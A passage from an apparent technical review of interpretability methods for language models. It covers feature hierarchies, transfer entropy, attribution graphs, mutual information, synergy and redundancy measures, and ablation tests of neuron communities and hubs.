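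A feature that is active on 95% of images would pass the 0.9 cut-off as a parent of almost anything, even unrelated features. Grandien and colleagues therefore removed from their graphs any feature whose children made up 5% or more of the dictionary. They also required at least 20 firings in 500,000 samples and dropped very small hierarchies. If an arrow ran from birds to chickens and another from chickens to eggs, they deleted any direct arrow from birds to eggs.

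The result depended heavily on the SAE, even when the CLIP activations were the same. An ordinary SAE gave a graph of 2,120 features, nearly all on two levels. An SAE trained at several levels of sparsity at once gave 3,341 features, with 1,147 of them on the third level or deeper. A third type, which chooses features one at a time to explain what the previous ones left unexplained, gave no edges at all.

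Grandien and colleagues also varied the cut-off. Very high values made the graphs noticeably smaller, but the comparison between types of SAE stayed much the same. This supports their conclusions about which SAEs produce better hierarchies, but it doesn't show that any particular arrow would remain at a different cut-off.

Absorption is a serious problem for this method. In the earlier example with words starting with S, it would remove the arrow completely, because the two features no longer fire together. Grandien and colleagues also describe a "soft" form, in which both features fire but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. They found a substantial number of families with this pattern in every type of SAE they tested.

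The arrows that remain don't always reflect a hierarchy of meaning. One CLIP feature was the parent of features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, probably because CLIP learned from captions that use the word "pool" for different things. Another parent feature, mainly for birds in flight, had child features for the moon and for plants. None of these arrows can be causal, since all the features in one graph come from the same layer or image vector.

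### Transfer entropy

Time offers another way to draw arrows. One can compare A's activity at one step with B's activity at the next, but this lagged MI doesn't distinguish influence from shared history. If a topic makes both features fire in long runs, the past of each will help predict the future of the other. Schreiber proposed transfer entropy to deal with this. It measures what A's past adds to a prediction of B that already uses B's own past:

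T(A → B) = MI(Bₜ₊₁, Aₜ | Bₜ)

where Aₜ and Bₜ can each stand for several past steps.

Suppose A is a fair coin toss on every token, and B copies A's previous value with a 10% error rate. On any single token, A and B are independent, so their MI is zero. The transfer entropy is 0.53 bits from A to B and zero from B to A, which matches the true direction of influence.

In one simulation, Schreiber used a row of simple systems in which influence could pass in only one direction. At one setting, the systems settled into a repeating two-step pattern. Their MI was 1 bit, although no information was passing between them, and the transfer entropy was correctly zero. In a recording of a sleeping patient with apnoea, lagged MI was nearly the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was higher from heart rate to breathing than the reverse. Schreiber notes that heart rate and breathing could both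 be responding to an outside trigger.

Applying transfer entropy to language model features requires choosing what counts as time. If the steps are tokens and all features come from one layer, transfer entropy mostly measures word order. A feature for "New" would transfer information to one for "York" because writers put the words in that order. When the model processes a fixed text, the first feature can't affect the second, because both are in the same layer. But when the model generates the text, the first feature can affect the second by influencing which word comes next.

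The steps could also be layers, but GPT-2 small has only 12, and B's "own past" would have to be a matching feature in the previous layer, which often doesn't exist.

Another obstacle is the amount of data needed. *Priors in Time* found that as many as 500 earlier tokens can matter for a token's activations. Even a ten-token window for two on/off features gives 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations of their past activity and one feature's next state. A dictionary of 24,576 features has 604 million ordered pairs to test. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) discusses the same problem for token sequences and treats transfer entropy over a limited window as a practical substitute for directed information, which uses the whole preceding text but is hard to estimate.

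Even a perfect estimate of transfer entropy would not show causation. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, demonstrate this with a row of on/off cells, each of which updates based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. They measured one neighbour's causal effect by calculating what would happen if its state were set by hand. The average effect was 0.52 bits, but the transfer entropy was 0.08 bits, or 0.19 after they accounted for the other neighbour.

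Much of this gap arose where the cells repeated a regular cycle. Each cell's past was enough to predict its next state, so knowing the neighbour's state added almost nothing to the prediction, even though changing the neighbour would have changed the cell.

Transfer entropy can also overstate causal influence. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) gives an example in which a hidden variable drives two others. Transfer entropy suggested that one of the two had a lasting influence on the other, but direct intervention had an effect only over much shorter times.

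Transfer entropy is most useful when researchers can't intervene, as with a recording of a heartbeat. They need it less for language models, because they can rerun a model with any feature switched off.

### Arrows from the model's weights

Researchers can also derive arrows from weights. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts features of Gemma 2 2B into 270 groups with similar activity, called parcels. It then draws arrows between parcels using each SAE feature's encoder direction, which determines what activates the feature, and its decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction.

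For a feature f in an earlier layer and a feature g in a later one, the score is

s(f → g) = cosine similarity of f's decoder direction and g's encoder direction

The arrow from one parcel to another is the average of this score over all feature pairs in which the first parcel's feature is in the earlier layer. Most parcels can have arrows in both directions, because their features may come from several layers. Sun and colleagues separately measure the correlation between the parcels' activity, and note that correlation alone doesn't establish directed influence.

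The weights don't depend on the text the model reads, so the text can't create an arrow directly, though it still affects the parcels. The score shows only that g would respond to f's direction if that direction reached it unchanged. It leaves out attention, the MLP blocks in between and how often f fires. Averaging can also hide strong links. If ten of 1,000 pairs have a cosine of 0.5 and the rest have zero, the arrow between the parcels has a weight of 0.005. Sun and colleagues tested parcels by changing their activity, but those tests don't confirm individual arrows.

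Large weights can also connect features that never fire together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) calls this interference and attributes it to millions of features sharing one residual stream. The paper studied cross-layer transcoders, whose features can each contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. For one feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

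Their remedy multiplies each weight by a measure of co-activation:

adjusted weight = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

V is the original weight, aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the earlier and later features, and E is the average over a body of text. If the two features never fire together, the result is zero. Many more of the game feature's strongest links made sense after this adjustment.

This is a good use for co-activation data, because the weights provide the direction and the data remove links the model never uses. But Ameisen and colleagues found that the co-activation term could dominate, giving high scores to pairs with extremely small weights. The method also misses inhibition. A feature that reliably suppresses another never fires alongside it, so the adjusted weight between them is zero however strong the suppression.

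### Influence on a single prompt

An attribution graph shows which features influenced one another on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one by replacing the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, adding terms that correct its errors on the prompt, and holding the model's attention patterns fixed. Each feature's input is then the sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The weight of an edge is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the total weight of all direct paths to the later one.

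In one example, the model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had paths from features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to features for saying "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for one of the words, the features for its first letter also weakened.

A dependence network could easily miss this connection. Most uses of the word "digital" have nothing to do with acronyms, so a feature for the word and a feature for saying "D" might have very little MI over a large body of text. Conversely, two features that fire together because of a shared topic may have high MI but no edge between them in any attribution graph.

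Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by ablating earlier features and measuring the change in later ones. Influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation. This is much better evidence of causal influence than the weak relation Balcells and colleagues found for co-activation scores, although the two studies used different models and kinds of features.

The graphs still describe a replacement for the model. When the researchers changed a feature's activity, the effects one layer later were similar in the replacement and the original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement got worse over further layers.

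Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out part of the explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally", but not to the repeated "Aunt" that caused the model to attend to it.

Merging attribution graphs from many prompts into one network is difficult because the same behaviour may involve different features on each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them.

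## Nonlinear dependence and dependence among three or more features

Researchers usually prefer MI to correlation because it detects every kind of dependence between two variables. MI is zero only if the variables are independent, while correlation detects only relations that are linear or at least roughly monotonic, as Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) note in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. This is an advantage for activations that can take many values, but not for units that are only on or off. Both measures miss any dependence that appears only when three or more units are considered together.

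### A relation that correlation misses

Suppose a neuron's activation is −1, 0 or 1, each on a third of tokens, and a feature fires at −1 and 1 but not at 0. Their correlation is zero, because the tokens at −1 cancel those at 1. But the neuron's activation fully determines whether the feature fires, so their MI equals the feature's entropy, 0.64 nats.

Neurons in gated MLPs can behave this way, because their activations are positive on some inputs and negative on others. But if we treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, as in Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, each unit has a phi of 0.5 with the feature, so both relations can be found with correlation.

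### Why MI finds no extra pairs among on/off units

If two on/off units have firing rates p and q and are both active in a share c of observations, phi is zero only if c = pq. As in the derivation of φ²/2, c − pq determines how far all four cells of the table are from chance. If it is zero, the units are independent and their MI is zero. MI therefore can't detect a dependent pair of on/off units that phi would miss.

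Two variables with r and s states can depart from independence in (r − 1)(s − 1) separate ways, and a correlation measures only one of them. Two on/off units can depart from independence in only one way, which correlation measures. In the U-shaped example, the neuron has three states and the feature has two, so they can also depart from independence in a second way that correlation doesn't measure.

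Once researchers have reduced features to on or off, as in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the ability to detect nonlinear relations is no longer a reason to choose MI over phi. The choice then changes only how pairs rank, though this can still change the network a great deal because raw MI gives higher scores to common features.

### Keeping activation strengths

To detect nonlinear relations, researchers have to keep some information about how strongly each feature fires. The simplest way is to sort activations into bins. Zero needs its own bin, and the positive activations can be split into, for example, four equal groups. Ten bins with equal numbers of tokens won't work for a feature that fires on one token in 1,000, because all nine boundaries would fall at zero. More bins show finer detail but increase the upward bias of the mutual-information estimate.

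Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, avoid bins by using distances between observations. Their method, known as KSG, works as follows:

1. For each observation, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3. The distance between two observations is the larger of their differences in the two activations.
2. Count how many other observations are closer than this in the first activation alone (n₁), and how many in the second alone (n₂).
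3. With N observations, estimate MI as ψ(k) + ψ(N) − the average of [ψ(n₁ + 1) + ψ(n₂ + 1)].

ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If the activations were independent, about n₁n₂/N observations should be close in both. The formula compares this with the k that actually are.

The neighbourhoods are small where data are dense and large where they are sparse. A large k gives a coarser estimate, similar to using few bins (*Evaluation of Mutual Information Estimators for Time Series*, 2009). *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (Gao, Oh and Viswanath, 2016) proved that the estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate.

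But KSG assumes continuous variables, and SAE activations are mostly exact zeros. In the earlier example of two features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens, both are off on more than 99.8% of tokens. These observations all lie at the same point, so their nearest neighbours are at distance zero and no observation is closer. With a million tokens and k = 3, the formula gives each of them about 15.9 nats, whether or not the features are related. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) adapts the nearest-neighbour approach to data that mix repeated values with continuous ones.

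Another solution is to separate firing from strength. The MI of two features' activations is exactly the sum of four parts:

- the MI of their on/off states
- p × the MI between the first feature's strength and whether the second fires, on tokens where the first is on
- q × the MI between the second feature's strength and whether the first fires, on tokens where the second is on
- c × the MI between the two strengths, on tokens where both are on

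Suppose a temperature feature fires on 1% of tokens, with strength 1 for cold, 2 for mild and 3 for hot, all equally common. A feature for extreme weather fires at a fixed strength on cold and hot but not on mild. Among tokens where the temperature feature fires, the relation between the two features is U-shaped and their correlation is zero. The total MI is 0.040 nats, of which the on/off states account for 0.034 and the temperature feature's strength for 0.006. A network built from on/off states would miss the U shape but still include the edge, since phi between those states is 0.82.

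Strength matters more when two features fire independently but their strengths are closely related when both fire. Suppose each fires on 30% of observations, and on the 9% where both do, their strengths follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8. The on/off MI is zero, but the strengths add 0.09 × 0.51 ≈ 0.046 nats, nearly five times the MI of the common pair in the earlier example. Ordinary correlation of the activations would also detect this relation, because it is linear. When features fire independently, MI would be needed only if their strengths were related nonlinearly.

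Estimating the strength parts takes a lot of data. The rare pair fires together on only 500 of a million tokens, and two unrelated features with the same firing rates would fire together on about one. Nearest-neighbour searches also can't use the matrix product that counts co-firings for all pairs at once. A compromise is to build the network from on/off states and examine strengths only for pairs that fire together often.

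### Dependence that no pair shows

In a hypothetical collection of short reviews, each review calls something "good", "not good", "bad" or "not bad". One feature fires on the word "good", another on negation, and a third on approving reviews.

| Review | "Good" feature | Negation feature | Approval feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | On | Off | On |
| not good | On | On | Off |
| bad | Off | Off | Off |
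| not bad | Off | On | On |

The approval feature fires when exactly one of the other two does, a rule called exclusive-or. If the four reviews are equally common, every pair of features has an MI of 0 bits. But any two features together determine the third, so they provide 1 bit of information about it. A pairwise network would have no edges between the three features, however much text the researchers used and whatever threshold they chose.

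Negation is less common in practice. If only 10% of reviews contain "not", and "good" and "bad" remain equally common, the "good" feature has 0.53 bits of MI with approval. The negation feature still has no MI with either of the other two features, although it provides the remaining 0.47 bits of information about approval once we know whether the review says "good" or "bad". The network would link "good" to approval and leave negation unconnected. A linear regression that predicts approval from both features would also give negation a coefficient of zero, and the Ising model would miss the three-way relation because it contains only pairwise couplings.

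This problem is less serious for sparse features. If two unrelated features each fire on 0.1% of tokens, they almost never fire together, so "exactly one fires" is nearly the same as "at least one fires". A third feature that follows the exclusive-or rule therefore has a phi of 0.71 with each of them. Rare features can still have a purely three-way relation. Three features that fire at this rate can be independent in pairs even if, whenever two fire together, the third does too. In that case, two of them together give only about 0.000009 nats of information about the third, about 1/300 of the MI of the rare pair. Exclusive-or is a bigger concern for units that are often on, such as features counted over whole documents.

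Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, test for such relations directly by comparing the data with a model that reproduces every pairwise relation but has no three-way term. For three on/off features, the three-way term adds one parameter to the model, so the test uses the same chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

Triples are hard to test because a dictionary of 24,576 features has about 2.5 trillion of them. The Bonferroni threshold rises only from about 41 for pairs to 58 for triples, but storing one count per triple would take 10 terabytes. Data would also be scarce, because three unrelated features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens would fire together only once in a billion tokens on average.

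### Redundancy and synergy

The two features in the exclusive-or example are synergistic, meaning that together they carry information that neither carries alone. Features are redundant when each carries the same information separately. Liardi and colleagues give the example of two letters, which are redundant if they contain the same message and synergistic if one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it.

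Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, tries to measure both. It divides the information that two sources carry about a target into redundancy, synergy and a unique part for each source. The parts must satisfy three equations:

- MI(first source, target) = redundancy + unique to the first
- MI(second source, target) = redundancy + unique to the second
- MI(both sources, target) = redundancy + both unique parts + synergy

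Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so researchers need a separate definition of one part, usually redundancy. In the exclusive-or example, neither source alone carries information about the target. As long as no part can be negative, redundancy and both unique parts are therefore zero and synergy is 1 bit under any definition.

It does matter if the third feature fires only when both of the others do (an AND rule). If the two sources are independent and each on half the time, each carries 0.311 bits about the target, and together they carry 0.811. Van Santen and colleagues compare several definitions on this example:

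| Definition | Redundancy | Unique to each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least redundancy possible | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Dependency constraints | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| Minimum mutual information (MMI) | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 |

All values are in bits. MMI sets redundancy to the smaller of the two sources' MI with the target, which assumes the stronger source contains all the information about the target that the weaker one does. Because redundancy minus synergy is fixed, MMI also gives the most synergy of any definition without negative parts.

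The best-known dispute concerns a target that records two independent coin tosses. Williams and Beer's original measure and MMI both give 1 bit of redundancy between the tosses. Critics object that independent tosses share no information. But if we relabel the target's four outcomes A to D, it is less obvious that redundancy must be zero, since either toss rules out half of them.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to partial information decomposition and find no consensus. Some of the disagreement can't be resolved because desirable properties conflict. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that no measure can have all three of these properties: parts that are never negative, results that don't change under relabelling, and a chain rule for targets with several components. A claim that some units are "synergistic" is therefore incomplete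 without the definition used.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive study of synergy inside language models. Its nodes are larger than neurons or SAE features. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, each node is an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, each node is an expert, one of several networks from which the model selects a few for each token.

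They gave the models ten prompts in each of six categories, from grammar correction to imagining conversations, and then took these steps:

1. Generate a 100-token response to each prompt. At every token, record each node's activity as the length (L2 norm) of its output vector.
2. For each pair of nodes, measure how much information their activity at one token carries about their joint activity at the next.
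3. Apply the four categories of partial information decomposition to both the earlier and the later token, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. This extension is called integrated information decomposition.
4. Take information that is synergistic at both tokens as the pair's synergy, and information that is redundant at both as its redundancy.
5. Average each node's scores over its partners, rank the nodes on synergy and on redundancy, and subtract the redundancy rank from the synergy rank.

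In all four model families, nodes in the middle layers had the highest synergy relative to redundancy, and nodes in the early and late layers had the lowest. The researchers also built networks with the pairwise scores as edge weights. The synergy networks had shorter paths between nodes, while the redundancy networks divided more clearly into communities. The researchers note similar patterns in the human brain.

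To check whether training produces the pattern, they examined versions of Pythia-1B saved at different stages of training. In the earliest versions, the scores showed no clear pattern across layers. The peak in the middle layers emerged gradually. This is good evidence that the architecture alone doesn't produce the peak, although the evidence comes from one model.

They also tested whether the synergistic nodes affect the models' behaviour. Switching nodes off in order of synergy changed next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order, which they repeated five times. Adding noise to the 25% of nodes with the highest synergy rank reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, much more than adding noise to random nodes. Adding noise to the most redundant nodes reduced it least.

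Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further on mathematics while updating only half of its attention heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the most synergistic half gave higher accuracy than updating a random half or the most redundant half, by about 1.4 and 5.0 standard deviations respectively, with five runs per method. These figures compare the gap with the variation between runs, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean the model solved many more problems. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

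These experiments show that the ranking identifies important nodes, but they don't show that synergy makes those nodes important. The highest-ranked nodes are mostly in the middle layers, which may matter for other reasons. Comparing the highest-ranked nodes with random nodes from the same layers would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of depth.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using responses to ten mathematics questions. The peak came somewhat earlier in the smallest model. In a Gemma model, accuracy again fell fastest when they removed the most synergistic heads first and slowest when they removed the most redundant heads first. They left out the first and last layers, so damage to those layers can't explain the difference, but they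 didn't match heads by layer either.

Zhang and colleagues used MMI and assumed that activity is Gaussian, so their scores depend only on correlations. An exclusive-or relation, in which no two variables are correlated, would get a synergy score of zero. Simple addition can produce a lot of synergy, however. If a target is the sum of two independent Gaussian variables and Gaussian noise, all with equal variance, the two variables carry 0.55 nats of information about the target, and MMI counts 0.35 of those nats as synergy. High synergy in such a study therefore doesn't show that heads combine information nonlinearly.

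### Synergy beyond pairs

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that the earlier synergistic-core study, which Rosas also worked on, measures synergy only between pairs of nodes. It can therefore detect information that two heads carry jointly, but not information that requires three. For example, three independent heads might each be active half the time, with a target that is on whenever an odd number of them are active. Any two of the heads together would carry no information about the target, but all three would determine it.

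A full decomposition becomes impractical as sources are added. It has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas suggest decomposing small groups or using a single score for the balance between redundancy and synergy. They also recommend checking the results against shuffled data that keep each node's activity over time, and against a second definition of redundancy.

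*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) examined groups of three attention heads in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama. For each of 500 mathematics questions, the paper records which tokens each head attends to most and treats the whole sequence as one symbol. It found every group of three to be redundant.

This result probably comes from the small sample. Most pairs of heads in BERT's first layer had an MI of about 6.215 nats, which is ln 500, the highest value that 500 examples allow. Two heads reach this limit if each has a different sequence for every question. They then appear to determine each other completely, even if they are unrelated, and any three such heads appear perfectly redundant. The study therefore doesn't show whether groups of three heads are redundant or synergistic.

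### Nonlinear combinations of features

An SAE may also leave out nonlinear combinations of features that are present in the model's activations. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained an SAE with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. A second network then used the features to predict what the SAE had failed to reconstruct. One part of this network added up weighted features, and another used products of features, which can represent relations such as exclusive-or.

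The second network reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, but 95.5% of its correction came from the linear part. Claflin also trained the SAE together with both parts, and measured how much each part reduced the disturbance to the model's predictions caused by replacing the original activations with the reconstruction. The linear part alone reduced it by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so adding the nonlinear part to the linear one gained only one percentage point.

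Claflin's evidence that a nonlinear combination affects behaviour is also weak. It relies mainly on one interaction between formality and emotion (p = 0.027), for a unit chosen from 7,500 because it responded strongly to the test sentences. The second network left about 77% of the SAE's error unexplained, and the study doesn't show how much of that is nonlinear.

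## What communities and hubs have been shown to do

Researchers who map language models usually start from pairwise scores and then look for larger structure in the graph, such as communities or hubs. It is tempting to conclude that the model uses the units in a community together. For that to follow, five things have to be true:

1. The group also appears in text that the researchers did not use to find it.
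2. Switching the group off changes the model's output more than switching off equally many comparable units.
3. The change affects one kind of output instead of damaging the model in general.
4. Several members contribute, so no single unit explains the effect.
5. Grouping units by their dependence finds such groups more often than other ways of grouping them.

Researchers have tested each of these, but rarely all on the same groups.

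### How the studies formed their groups

Five recent studies provide most of the evidence, and none of them weights its edges by MI. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) build a separate graph for each text. Each node is one coordinate of a layer's output vector, and each edge is weighted by the correlation between two coordinates across the text's tokens.

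Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, build a graph for each prompt. They take the five strongest SAE features at each token and link features in neighbouring layers if their correlation over the prompt exceeds 0.9. They remove features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text and treat each connected piece of the remaining graph as a group. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (ICML 2026 workshop), build a co-activation network of transcoder features for each layer.

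In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) borrow independent component analysis (ICA) from research on brain scans. ICA treats the recorded activity as a mixture of a few signals that are as independent of each other as possible. Liu and colleagues call a group of units with large weights on the same signal a functional network.

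Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, link neurons that matter for the same predictions. At the last token of each prompt, they multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction with respect to that activation, then take the absolute value as the neuron's score. For each prompt, they keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They connect two neurons if they appear in these lists together much more often than expected by chance. They then run the Leiden algorithm at six resolutions to find communities, and keep those with at most 128 neurons.

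| Study | Units | Score | Data and threshold | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Layer coordinates in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models | Correlation | About 10,000 texts per model, 256 to 1,024 tokens each; all edges, or as few as the top 1% | Switched off hubs |
| Deng and colleagues | SAE features in Gemma 2 2B | Correlation | One prompt per graph; above 0.9 | Switched off and amplified groups |
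| Liu and colleagues | MLP outputs in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B | ICA weight | 100 texts per dataset; large weights only | Switched off groups, or everything else |
| Shilov and colleagues | Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | Joint appearances in the top five | 10 million prompts; at least 5 joint appearances and 8 standard deviations above chance | Switched off groups, or everything else in their layers |
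| Deng and Jin | Transcoder features in Gemma 3 270M and 1B | Co-activation | 1 million tokens | None reported |

The thresholds are not equally strict. A correlation of 0.9 is easier to reach in Deng and colleagues' data because their prompts are only a few dozen tokens long. If two features fire only on the word "China" in a prompt, their correlation is exactly 1. Many edges may therefore show only that two features in neighbouring layers responded to the same word, so most of the evidence has to come from the interventions.

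Shilov and colleagues' rule is much stricter. They consider about 92 billion pairs of neurons. If every neuron appeared on the lists equally often and independently, two neurons would appear together about 1.2 times in 10 million prompts. They would need 11 joint appearances to get an edge, and only about 7,000 of these pairs would reach that number by chance.

### Predicting performance from the graph

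Before looking at hubs, Zheng and colleagues trained a probe on the whole graph of correlations to predict perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A probe is a small model that takes another model's internal activity as input. For GPT-2, the probe reached an R² of 0.91 on new texts, compared with 0.39 for a similar probe that used activations. With only 1% of the edges, R² was still above 0.6. Graphs from middle layers predicted perplexity best, and the method also worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

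The two probes had very different amounts of information, since a layer of GPT-2 has 768 activations but about 295,000 pairs of activations. The graph may also reveal what kind of text the model is reading. Code, lists and fiction probably produce different correlations, and some are easier to predict than others. A probe could use these differences even if the correlations played no part in the model's predictions.

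Text length may also explain part of the result. Correlations between unrelated coordinates vary about twice as much over 256 tokens as over 1,024, and models usually predict later tokens better because they have more context. Comparing texts of the same kind and length would show how much of the result remains.

### Groups and hubs that recur

To find hubs, Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs of two small Qwen2.5 models over their whole collection of texts and picked the 50 coordinates with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of these were also hubs in the graph of every text. The hubs are stable, although this could be because a few coordinates behave unusually on all text.

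The groups that Deng and colleagues found were also consistent across prompts. The main group for China was identical whether the prompt asked for the country's capital or its currency. But both prompts contain the word "China", so some of this agreement is expected.

Liu and colleagues got more mixed results. For news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code, they extracted ten functional networks from 100 texts combined, then looked for similar ones in each of another 100 texts. Their counts add up to 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. Two networks counted as similar if they shared more than 20% of their combined units, so two networks of 30 units each could match with only 11 in common.

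Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks per text are too few to find the matches. Even if so, there is little evidence that the networks recur in the largest model they tested. *FNF* (2026), which uses a related form of ICA, reports that each family of language models has its own functional networks.

Shilov and colleagues have the best evidence that communities recur. They found their communities in one set of 10 million prompts and tested them on another. The share of prompts on which a community passed their tests was almost the same in both sets (10.2% and 10.3%).

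### What happens when a group or hub is switched off

Zheng and colleagues set 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models to zero and tested the models on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. Disabling random coordinates reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Disabling the coordinates with the highest activation reduced it by at least 20%, and disabling the hubs reduced it by 45% in the smallest model and 70% in the largest.

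These seem to be relative drops. The largest model normally gets about 80% of MMLU questions right and the smallest about 47%, so both would have fallen to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The larger model's bigger drop would then only reflect its higher starting score. The hubs clearly matter more than the other coordinates tested, but scores near chance don't show what the hubs did.

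Removing the coordinates with the fewest strong correlations did much less damage. When Zheng and colleagues disabled a quarter of a middle layer's coordinates this way, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about 12% of its accuracy. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) applies a similar idea to groups found with ICA.

Liu and colleagues switched off all ten functional networks in GPT-2 at once. These networks together contain less than 2% of the MLP outputs, but accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 92% to 54%, close to guessing. Switching off a random 15% of outputs left accuracy at 91%. Random units are a weak comparison, however, because ICA may simply pick out units with large activations, and Zheng and colleagues' results show that removing such units does far more damage than removing random ones.

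The networks also differed widely in how much they affected accuracy. On a news classification task with a normal accuracy of 86%, switching off one network of 15 outputs reduced accuracy to 68%, while switching off another of the same size reduced it only to 85%. Six of the ten networks each reduced accuracy by less than 2.5 percentage points when switched off. The fact that a group of units forms a network therefore does not reliably show that the group matters for a task.

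In Qwen2.5-3B, switching off the ten networks reduced accuracy on film reviews from 84% to zero. Guessing would score about 50%, so zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. This looks like general damage rather than the loss of one skill.

### Changing one answer and leaving others alone

Deng and colleagues have better evidence that a group can represent something specific. When asked for the capital of China, Gemma 2 2B normally answers "Beijing" with 97% probability. After they switched off the group for China, the model's top answers were the capitals of other countries, "Madrid" (39%), "Warsaw" (10%) and "Rome" (9.5%).

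They also steered the model towards different answers by switching off one group and amplifying another. When they replaced the China group with the Nigeria group, for example, the model answered "English" to a question about China's language. They tested three tasks, with ten countries, 11 English words and eight verbs. They asked the questions in a new format without examples to see whether the groups worked outside the prompts in which they were found.

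| Task | Different country or word | Different question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The percentages measure how often the model gave the answer that the amplified groups should produce. The verb task includes synonyms, antonyms, past tenses, capitalisation and first letters. Deng and colleagues think attention heads may handle some of these better than features do.

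The effects were specific for countries but less so for verbs. With country groups switched off, the model still answered all the other country questions correctly and 93% of the translation questions. With verb groups switched off, its accuracy fell to 73% on countries, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions.

These results apply to groups that the researchers selected by hand, partly by looking at what happened when they switched each one off. For translation and verbs, they combined several groups into one. The success rates therefore don't measure how often a typical connected group has a clear function. When the researchers repeated the translation task with transcoder features instead of SAE features, steering succeeded only about 27% of the time, so the result may depend heavily on the dictionary.

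### Groups that are enough by themselves

If a group is responsible for a behaviour, it should also be able to produce that behaviour without the other units. Liu and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 by keeping functional networks and switching off all other MLP outputs. With ten networks, which contained 58 outputs, accuracy on film reviews was only 52%. It returned to its normal 92% with 512 networks, which together contained 1,357 of the 9,216 outputs. The model can therefore do the task with about 15% of its MLP outputs, but 512 networks are too many to count as one group.

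Shilov and colleagues require much smaller groups to pass three tests. They measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change with KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. A community explains a prompt in one or more layers if

- switching off the community's neurons in those layers gives a KL divergence of at least 0.7
- switching off all the other MLP neurons in those layers gives at most 0.2
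- switching off all the MLP neurons in those layers, including the community, gives at least 0.7.

In the last two tests, a few neurons that matter on more than 20% of prompts stay on. The last test checks that the layers matter for the prediction, because if they didn't, any community would seem to be enough.

At least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts, in at least four layers for 8.7%, and in at least twelve for 3.3%. Communities with at most 16 neurons were enough for 6.7% of prompts. A community that passes accounts for what the MLP blocks in the tested layers contribute, while the model's attention blocks and other layers work normally.

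One community, of six neurons in six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Switching off these neurons in 8,000 prompts that ended in "an" gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while switching off six random neurons changed almost nothing. Keeping only these six and four of the frequently important neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

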